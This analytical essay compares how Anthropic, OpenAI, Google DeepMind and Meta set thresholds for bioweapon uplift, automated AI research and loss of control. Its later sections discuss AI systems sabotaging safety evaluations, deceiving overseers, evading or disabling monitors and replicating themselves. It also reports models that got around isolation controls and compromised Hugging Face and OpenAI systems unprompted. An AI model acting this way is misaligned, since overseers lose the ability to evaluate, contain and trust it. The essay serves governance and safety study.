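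The new threshold covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". A footnote suggests there are hundreds of such people.

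The revision raised the bar for the model's contribution and lowered it for the harm. Take a team with a 1% chance of developing a particular weapon alone and a 20% chance with a leading specialist, and two hypothetical models:

- Model A raises the team's chance to 6%, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19. That is significant help, so the model meets the February threshold. It does not meet the May threshold, because a specialist would still be much more useful.
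- Model B raises the chance to 20%, for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19. It meets the May threshold but not the February one.

The first change probably matters more for models that are improving gradually. A model is likely to become a useful assistant to such a team well before it can replace the team's most valuable member, and the threshold no longer covers the period in between. But Anthropic's February wording was vague, and the company may always have meant something close to replacement.

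Anthropic describes the revision as a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in which Anthropic argues that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold also place them below the new one. That is plausible where the reason was that a model gave little help, since such a model could not replace a specialist. It does not follow where the reason was that the resulting harm would be too small, because Anthropic lowered the amount of harm required. The argument also does not address a future model that would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

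The new text is easier to apply because it specifies what the team has, what it lacks and roughly when to set the baseline, whereas "significantly help" left all of this to the assessor. It may well track the threat better, as Anthropic says, but the policy's change log does not explain what was wrong with the old threshold or what new threat modeling led to the revision.

### Precautionary decisions and a laboratory trial

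Developers began acting on the lower thresholds in 2025, mostly without concluding that a model had crossed them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people who have basic training. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as High in July, and it was still taking this approach with Astra in September 2026. Google DeepMind was in a similar position for a time with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but not with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic argued in its system cards up to Claude Opus 4.8 that its models remained below the threshold for novel weapons.

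The best public evidence on beginners comes from a trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

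Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actually completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
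| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance, and the difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. But the group with AI got further on average, with a larger share of participants completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 beginners could do a task unaided, about 14 would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26.

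With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. So it doesn't show that the precautions of 2025 were unnecessary, but it weakens the case that models had actually reached a non-expert threshold by then.

The trial matches parts of several threat models but none completely. The participants resemble OpenAI's novices and the people described in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The comparison group is closest to Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. A real attacker would face further obstacles, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. But a real attacker might also have more time than the participants, who had 156 hours, or about four full working weeks. Anthropic's 2025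 threshold assumed up to a year.

Participants also may not have used the models very well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, although heavier users did no better than others on the cell culture task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and developers have released much more capable models since.

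The gap between test scores and practical help should concern developers most. The researchers chose these models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet in one of the core tasks the models often gave participants incorrect answers, which an expert might have noticed but a beginner often can't. Developers still rely heavily on such tests. OpenAI derives one of its indicative thresholds from the scores of PhD scientists, and Meta compares some results with the performance of experts. But a model can beat an expert on written questions without making a beginner competent in a laboratory. These tests are therefore better at showing that a model is below the threshold than that it has crossed it.

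For this reason, the Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence. It also cautions that information alone may not enable someone to overcome the practical obstacles, and says that crossing the non-expert threshold should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards.

A trial like this would be much harder to run for novel weapons. To test Anthropic's new threshold directly, researchers would have to compare well-funded teams that have a world-leading specialist with similar teams that have only the model. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist, so researchers could not recruit enough teams for a reliable result. The decision will therefore have to rest mainly on expert judgment and indirect tests.

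## AI research automation as an indirect harm

AI research automation is an indirect harm because it does no damage itself but makes other harms more likely, faster or harder to manage. If a model invents a better way to train other models, nobody is hurt until someone misuses one of those models or it acts against its developer's wishes. A model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon is a more direct danger, since it could contribute to deaths within months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon still have thresholds for AI research automation, and Meta has a threat scenario for it. California's SB 53 has no equivalent in its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a specific incident with deaths, injuries or financial losses.

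### From faster research to harm

Between them, the four largest frameworks contain five routes from automated research to harm, most of them only a sentence long.

| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for someone who steals the model | Yes |
| Safeguards and evaluation fall behind | Not stated separately | Yes | Yes, for society as a whole | Yes |
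| Power shifts between states or firms | Yes | Not stated | Perhaps, as "structural risks" | Not stated |
| A stolen model is worth more | Yes, in its recommended safeguards | Requires strong security without giving this reason | Yes | Not stated |
| Misaligned systems shape their successors | Yes | Only as a risk to human control | Mentions misalignment but gives no steps | Not stated |

One way automated AI research could cause harm is by making other threats arrive sooner. Anthropic writes that it alone could speed up AI progress until every other threat in its table develops "very quickly". For example, a model that can help novices make weapons might arrive in one year instead of two.

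Earlier arrival matters most if protection takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose the town council needs six months to test each new lock-picking tutor and get residents to fit better locks. If a new tutor comes out every year, the council has six months to spare, but if tutors come out twice as often, it has none. At five times the original pace, a new tutor comes out about every ten weeks, and two more are on sale before the council has dealt with the first. OpenAI describes this route most directly when it warns that its oversight might not keep up after a major acceleration.

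Of the four developers, only Anthropic explicitly describes the shift in power. Its threshold covers research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. If a developer is six months ahead of a rival and then doubles its pace for a year while the rival's pace stays the same, its lead grows to 18 months, measured at the old pace. Anthropic doesn't describe what a state or company would do with such a lead.

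Google DeepMind puts most of its reasoning about research automation in its notes on security, as it does for cyberattacks. Someone who steals a model that is good at AI research also gets help in building more powerful models, including ones with other dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind therefore recommends stronger security for research automation than for weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 4 on RAND's scale for a model that automates research, but level 3 for one that speeds it up, because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief.

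The last route is sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic points out that by the time AI does most of the research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety. A misaligned model could then distort that evidence or influence how the next model is trained.

### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two levels for AI research automation. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms.

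When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept only a single threshold, which included the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 settled on the progress of AI. Under version 3.4, the current policy, there are two ways to meet the threshold:

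- **Substitution:** Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

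Two changes make Anthropic's threshold harder to reach in version 3.4 than in version 3.1. Version 3.1 required progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires it also to be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. If the expected rate is 1 and the fastest past rate was 1.3, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.6. Version 3.1 also required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, which is a weaker condition than the one in version 3.4.

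OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research and improve itself repeatedly, as shown by either a "leading indicator" or a "lagging indicator." The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in one-fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

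OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator only after several months of faster progress. It gives four weeks as an example of one-fifth of the time a model generation took in 2024, which implies that a generation then took about 20 weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that the faster pace would last, it would have built about three generations by then, as much progress as in 60 weeks at the 2024 rate. Judging the leading indicator early is therefore much more useful for preventing harm.

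Google DeepMind also has two levels. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. At either level, Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the model's weights, and a safety case before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. It does not require a safety case for further development, even though faster research would lead to more dangerous models through that development.

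In Meta's scenario TS.1.1, AI development accelerates until new capabilities and behaviors emerge faster than the organization can evaluate them. Meta lists this scenario under the loss of its ability to evaluate AI safety before deployment. A model would enable it by consistently completing, without help, tasks typical of a researcher working to advance AI. Meta doesn't measure the pace of research directly, but one practical sign of the scenario would be benchmark saturation, when a test becomes too easy to measure further improvement, as Cybench did for Meta's models by July 2026.

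### Putting the numbers on one scale

Anthropic's rule gives a speed multiple of 2, and OpenAI's lagging indicator gives 5, since it describes the same improvement in one-fifth of the time. Because AI progress compounds, the resulting gains differ by much more than these multiples do. In an example in Anthropic's policy, training compute normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At that rate, fitting two years of progress into one would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and fitting five years into one would produce a gain of about 59,000 times (9^5).

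These multiples refer to AI progress as a whole, and researchers must speed up by much more to produce them. If compute still grows threefold in a year, reaching 81 requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, an improvement that normally takes three years. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't provide more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments are about equally important. In that model, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the output.

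If researchers produce L times as much as before, and Anthropic's example is right about the roles of compute and algorithms, overall progress is (1 + √L) ÷ 2 times as fast, which allows a rough comparison.

| Threshold | What the developer measures | Baseline | Overall pace | Researchers' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help given to each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | About 1.2, if an assistant doubles output | About 2 |
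| Anthropic, acceleration | Overall AI capabilities | Rate expected without AI's help, and fastest past rate | 2 | 9 |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Time needed for one generation of models | OpenAI's progress in 2024 | 5 | 81 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI progress | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" faster | Unclear |
| Meta, TS.1.1 | New capabilities compared with the speed of evaluation | Meta's own evaluation processes | Depends on the evaluations | Unclear |

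The converted figures are only illustrative. An AI assistant that runs around the clock might more than double a researcher's output, and researchers may need less computing power if AI helps them choose better experiments. The thresholds that depend on replacing staff can't be converted, because a model could do everyone's work at the same speed as before.

The two readings of Anthropic's February wording differed widely. According to the table, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only about a fifth, and doubling the overall pace would take about nine times the productivity. The lower reading, based on researchers' productivity, would probably have put Anthropic over the threshold by mid-2026, though the company described its choice between the two as a minor clarification. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated that coding agents alone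 had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate was based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it assumed the code was as good and as concise as before.

Identical multiples would be hard to compare if they were measured from different baselines. Suppose AI progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the average for 2018–2024. A developer now progressing at three times that average would be progressing at only twice the 2024 rate. OpenAI's multiple of 5, which is measured from 2024, would be 7.5 if measured from the 2018–2024 average.

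### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

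The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
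| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models the company has not released.

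METR also tentatively estimated that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

#### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. This reading is reasonable because 1.9 is very close to 2 and the threshold requires only that automation plausibly played a substantial part.

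On a stricter reading, the policy requires progress at double the rate Anthropic would have expected without AI, as well as double the fastest past rate. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. Actual progress was then only 1.6 times that pace, short of the required doubling. On these assumptions the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7, which is near the top of METR's interval. But 1.9 is an average since October 2025, so the pace by the following October may have been higher. The earlier period may also have included some help from AI, in which case 1.9 understates the difference AI has made.

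Estimates of researchers' output are fairly consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace would have taken four to nine times the output at first, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Anthropic staff informally estimate that their output is about 12 times higher, which gives an overall pace of about 2.2 in the formula above. Such reports are weak evidence because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind, as METR (2026) warned in its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report.

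#### The dispute over the August Risk Report

METR's May review found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Besides the problems with the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could automate research fully. That possibility had become the central question by August.

Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of this than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated. Anthropic could no longer point to its models failing them, so the rating depended much more on estimates of its own pace.

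According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version of the report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. Using one indicator from the private report, METR calculated that the pace was 1.97 times the earlier one, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

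METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a best guess but described the uncertainty poorly, because the policy attaches consequences to a factor of 2 and Anthropic's estimate was too close to that figure to rule it out. For weapons, Anthropic had released a model with stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

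Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason and follows from Anthropic's own threat model, since publishing a method that doubles one company's pace could double everyone's. But the same concern means that the more AI speeds up research, the less the developer can safely disclose. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss and stating its main conclusions freely. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

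#### Met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

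Anthropic's policy applies when the company either observes or expects double the rate of progress. A threshold based on expectation can give a warning before the danger arrives, while Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress. But expectations are harder to check. An outsider with all of Anthropic's test results could confirm or dispute an observed doubling, while an expected doubling also depends on private forecasts about models that don't exist yet.

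Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop development. Its plan at this level includes ambitious security projects, central records of all critical AI development, and Risk Reports with outside review. It had launched the security projects by April. Whether it must delay development still depends on what competitors do. Outside review can now become compulsory if Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report.

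The same evidence would have different consequences under the other frameworks. A doubled pace is probably "substantially" faster than historical rates, so a Google model that caused it would reach acceleration level 1 and need a safety case for release or high-risk internal use. At OpenAI, a model that raised researchers' output ninefold would be well past the High threshold, which requires strong security. But a doubled pace is far below the fivefold pace that defines Critical, so OpenAI would have no reason to halt development unless it judged that the leading indicator applied.

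### Does speed lead to harm?

None of the frameworks shows that a particular pace of research would cause a particular amount of harm. A skeptic can accept that AI research has doubled in speed and still doubt that anyone is in more danger, because faster research also brings forward medicines, better cyber-defenses and methods for controlling AI. If everything speeds up together, the balance between dangers and protections might not change. METR's review gives this objection some support, since it found the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low even though the company's pace of research might already have doubled.

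The frameworks don't explain their numbers either. The published reasoning would still fit if Anthropic had set its threshold at 1.5 or 3, and OpenAI at one-third or one-tenth of the time.

One reply is that the thresholds are meant to give warning before there is any harm to measure. OpenAI openly treats its High level as a signal to prepare for Critical. A threshold can serve this purpose even when current risk is low, since it would be useful to know that AI progress had doubled in speed even if harm had not yet risen.

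Waiting for direct evidence could also be dangerous if better models speed up research, which then produces better models sooner. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. But in Cotra's model, improvements also become harder to find, so AI has to multiply researchers' output by more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Whether the acceleration continues depends on which effect is stronger.

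The claim that protections would speed up at the same rate is also doubtful. AI can write tests and search for security flaws faster, but some safeguards depend on people and physical work. The 2025 trial with novices in a biology laboratory took eight weeks, however fast the models were. Hospitals still have to replace old equipment and legislatures have to pass laws. Developers can also use most of the additional research capacity to make models more capable.

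Of the routes from automated AI research to harm, falling behind on safeguards has the most evidence behind it. Anthropic's research tests, OpenAI's cyber tests and Meta's first-stage cyber tests all became too easy within a short time, and OpenAI misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face. These cases show that developers had little time to spare even before any further acceleration, but they don't prove that automated research was the cause, since tests also become too easy at an ordinary pace of progress. The routes through theft and shifts in power have much less evidence behind them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind explain them only in general terms.

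Developers could make the connection to harm much clearer by publishing how long they take to evaluate a new generation of models and put safeguards in place. If a company needs four months for this, and a new generation normally arrives every eight months, its oversight starts to fall behind once the pace of progress more than doubles. A company that needs six weeks could handle more than five times the normal pace. Meta's scenario comes closest to this reasoning because it compares the speed of development with the speed of evaluation, but Meta does not say how long its evaluations take.

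## How frameworks state loss of control and sabotage

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Sabotage is narrower and means that an AI system secretly damages something people have entrusted to it, such as a safety test or the training of the next model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each added or rewrote an entry on these dangers in the first half of 2026. Microsoft and xAI also list loss of control, but neither publishes a threshold for it.

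### Why the usual parts fit badly

Suppose the town council tires of recruiting volunteers to test each lock-picking tutor and gives the job to an AI inspector. The inspector could approve a tutor it should have rejected.

| Part of the threat model | Burglar with a tutor | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A resident who wants to burgle houses | The inspector itself |
| Baseline | What residents learn from books and videos | Perhaps the error rate of human inspectors |
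| Model's contribution | Better lessons | The entire act |
| Pathway | Learn the lock, get in, sell the goods | Approve a dangerous tutor; after that, almost anything |
| Outcome | Break-ins | Whatever the approved tutors make possible |
| Scale | 500 more break-ins a year | Unknown |

A developer assessing misuse can take for granted that some people want to cause harm, so it only has to work out what its model enables them to do. When the threat is sabotage by the model itself, the developer has to know about the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, because a model that could falsify a safety evaluation does no harm if it never would. The outcome of sabotage is also hard to specify. Wrongly approving a model causes no harm directly, and the harm that follows depends on which model was approved and how long the mistake went unnoticed.

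Release is also a less useful point at which to check for these dangers. Meta expects catastrophic misuse to come mainly through models it has deployed to others, but thinks loss of control could be about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with a deployed one.

The four developers reached their current entries by different routes.

| Developer | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
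| Anthropic | Replication threshold (2023), reduced to a checkpoint (2024); argument about misaligned goals, tied to an AI research threshold (2025) | Threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" (February) |
| Google DeepMind | Two "deceptive alignment" levels (February 2025); exploratory misalignment domain (September 2025) | One tracked level, in a domain shared with AI research (April) |
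| Meta | No entry | Two loss-of-control outcomes (April) |
| OpenAI | "Model autonomy" category (2023), split into one Tracked Category and two Research Categories (2025) | Three loss-of-control tiers in its legal document (May) |

### Failed controls in place of harms

Meta's definition of loss of control requires that people have lost control and cannot regain it. Meta lists two failures of control as its catastrophic outcomes, rather than the harms that could follow from them.

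| Outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment | AI development outpaces evaluation, or a model's behavior in tests consistently fails to predict its behavior in use |
| Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation | The model disables or corrupts the monitors, or adapts its behavior so that they miss what it is doing |

Meta chose these because its research and threat modeling found that many routes to loss of control pass through the same few failures. In a footnote, it connects them to catastrophic harm by assuming that such harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped performing as intended. Meta thinks it unrealistic to expect a system outside human control to perform as intended forever.

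Meta tests for these scenarios in two stages, as it does for cyberattacks. The first stage checks for basic abilities, such as finishing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or pursuing a second, conflicting task alongside the assigned one. A model that has any of these abilities goes on to more realistic tests, some of which measure whether monitors would catch it. If Meta can't rule out with reasonable confidence that the model could escape detection, it assumes the model can.

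Meta keeps a third failure, losing the ability to contain a model, on its "emerging" list and sets no threshold for it. This failure covers models that copy themselves elsewhere or acquire money and computing power, which is close to what Anthropic tried to measure in 2023.

### A dangerous situation

Anthropic describes a situation rather than a failure. In it, people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent, goal-directed work and subterfuge. The systems reach the threshold when it becomes plausible that their sabotage could substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic has since renamed the entry "misaligned AI in high-stakes settings".

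Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so Anthropic labels the column "capability or usage threshold". The same model could be below the threshold when it answers customers' questions and above it when it writes the code that trains its successor. A developer can therefore get back below the threshold by restricting access, without changing the model. It can also cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, which tests before release would not catch.

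Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. The entry also covers the possibility that someone deliberately directs the systems toward sabotage.

Anthropic recommends a safety argument that changes as the danger grows. At first, a developer can argue mainly that its models aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Later it will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive people or sabotage their work. Anthropic makes its own version of this argument in its Risk Reports and sabotage reports.

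### A critical level that became a tracked one

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a section on deceptive alignment, which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company took no view on how likely this was. It set two critical capability levels:

- **Level 1:** the model understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without extra safeguards the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The response was automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses.
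- **Level 2:** the company can't rule this out even with monitoring. It had no safeguard to offer yet, only research in progress.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the Level 1 definition almost word for word but made it a tracked capability level, the category for less severe harm. The company gives no reason for this in its list of changes. Reaching the level now leads to periodic risk assessments, and the company adds monitoring if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable without it. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to Level 2.

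The merger with AI research explains part of the change. Google DeepMind now holds that misalignment risks may begin at the tracked level and become severe at the levels where models speed up or automate AI research. This matches Anthropic's view of where sabotage would matter first. But no critical level covers misalignment in a stealthy model that is mediocre at research and helps to run a power grid.

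Version 3.1 is clearer in other ways. It explains how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and covers high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's security infrastructure.

### A second kind of actor

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats a misaligned model as another way for the harms it already tracks to come about. It considers separate safeguards for a malicious user who exploits the model and for a model that causes the harm by itself. A cyberattack does the same damage in either case, so this threat model keeps an outcome and a severity floor. To show that a model won't cause the harm alone, OpenAI can argue that:

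- the model can't carry out the task without help;
- its values, or its obedience to instructions, rule the harm out;
- people and monitoring systems would catch it in time;
- it lacks the access it would need.

This approach works only for harms already on the list. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication only as Research Categories because it considered their threat models not mature enough. The replication entry avoids the weakness of Anthropic's old threshold because it requires the model's actions to add up to severe harm. But it excludes cases where the model also uses abilities from a Tracked Category, such as when it hacks its way onto other computers, so it may miss some of the most likely forms of replication.

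The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

| Tier | Independent work | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Basic, and only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods |
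| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

Each tier combines two abilities that don't necessarily develop together. A model might match experts on long projects and still be easy to monitor, and OpenAI doesn't explain which tier such a model would belong to. OpenAI also doesn't attach a harm to any tier, though its definition of loss of control includes some harms because it uses the crimes listed in California's law.

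Loss of control is still not a Tracked Category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's leaders now give it more weight than that suggests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman treat human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Ability and tendency

A developer can write a threshold about what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, or both.

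| Entry | What the threshold measures | Where tendency comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ability | Second-stage tests, with example limits |
| Anthropic | Ability and use | Later versions of the safety argument |
| Google DeepMind | Ability | Can be enough on its own to make the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, undermining safeguards and sandbagging | "Ability and propensity" | Part of the definition |
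| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers | Ability | Not in the tiers |

OpenAI's wording is the riskiest if read strictly, because a model that could sabotage its safeguards but had never shown any inclination to would not meet the definition. OpenAI does not seem to intend this, because the response it requires for undermining safeguards refers to the discovered "capability and/or propensity", so either would be enough.

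The more cautious approach is to assume that a model intends harm. In 2025, Google DeepMind wanted developers to show that deployment would be safe "even if the model were trying" to undermine control. A developer that can show this doesn't need to know the model's motives. But this becomes harder to show as models improve, so Anthropic expects developers to need evidence about models' tendencies too. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

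Such evidence is hard to get because even a rare tendency matters in a heavily used system. If a company's AI agents do 100,000 tasks a day and sabotage 1 in 10,000, they sabotage ten a day. Finding no sabotage in 300 tests would rule out a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tests with no sabotage, and even those would prove little if the model recognized them as tests.

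Meta's limits, which it calls illustrative, are far looser than this. Once a model has the basic abilities, it should score at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also used, and at most 50% on another test, Agent Misalignment. If the first score counts honest answers and the second counts misconduct, a model could meet both limits while lying in 60% of cases and misbehaving in half. xAI's limit on lying, which it has since dropped, was stricter. Meta also considers other evidence, but these limits give little reassurance when a model might need to succeed only once to cause harm.

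Google DeepMind's framework gives the most weight to a model's propensities as a reason to accept its risk. At the tracked level, the company can accept the risk without further safeguards against misaligned behavior if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the necessary propensities. That is reasonable if the evidence is good, but the decision then depends entirely on evidence about propensities, which is the hardest kind to collect.

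### Does a failed control lead to catastrophe?

A practical advantage of Meta's approach is that a developer can check whether its monitoring is still accurate, even though it can't predict everything a badly tested model might lead to. Working monitoring can also catch some harms that nobody thought to list, which partly answers a criticism of OpenAI's 2025 framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argued that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. OpenAI had recognized the problem in 2023, when its first framework included a workstream for "unknown unknowns".

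The Hugging Face incident supports Meta's reasoning but shows gaps in its list. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. A list of final harms would probably have missed this one, but a list of controls could have included the isolation that failed. Meta's two outcomes don't cover that failure because containment is on the emerging list. Both of Meta's monitoring scenarios also involve a model that defeats a monitor, but no one was monitoring the model in this incident.

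The main objection to a threat model without an outcome is that it can't show how bad the harm would be. Suppose one model summarizes news articles and another manages a hospital's drug orders. If both can avoid their monitors equally well, the failure of control is the same, but the second model could kill people. Meta limits its definition to systems with "potential for significant real-world impact" but doesn't explain how much impact is significant. Severity matters when Meta decides how long a delay is worth accepting, or whether a model is "high" or "critical". For loss of control, Meta leaves that classification to further threat modeling and safety cases.

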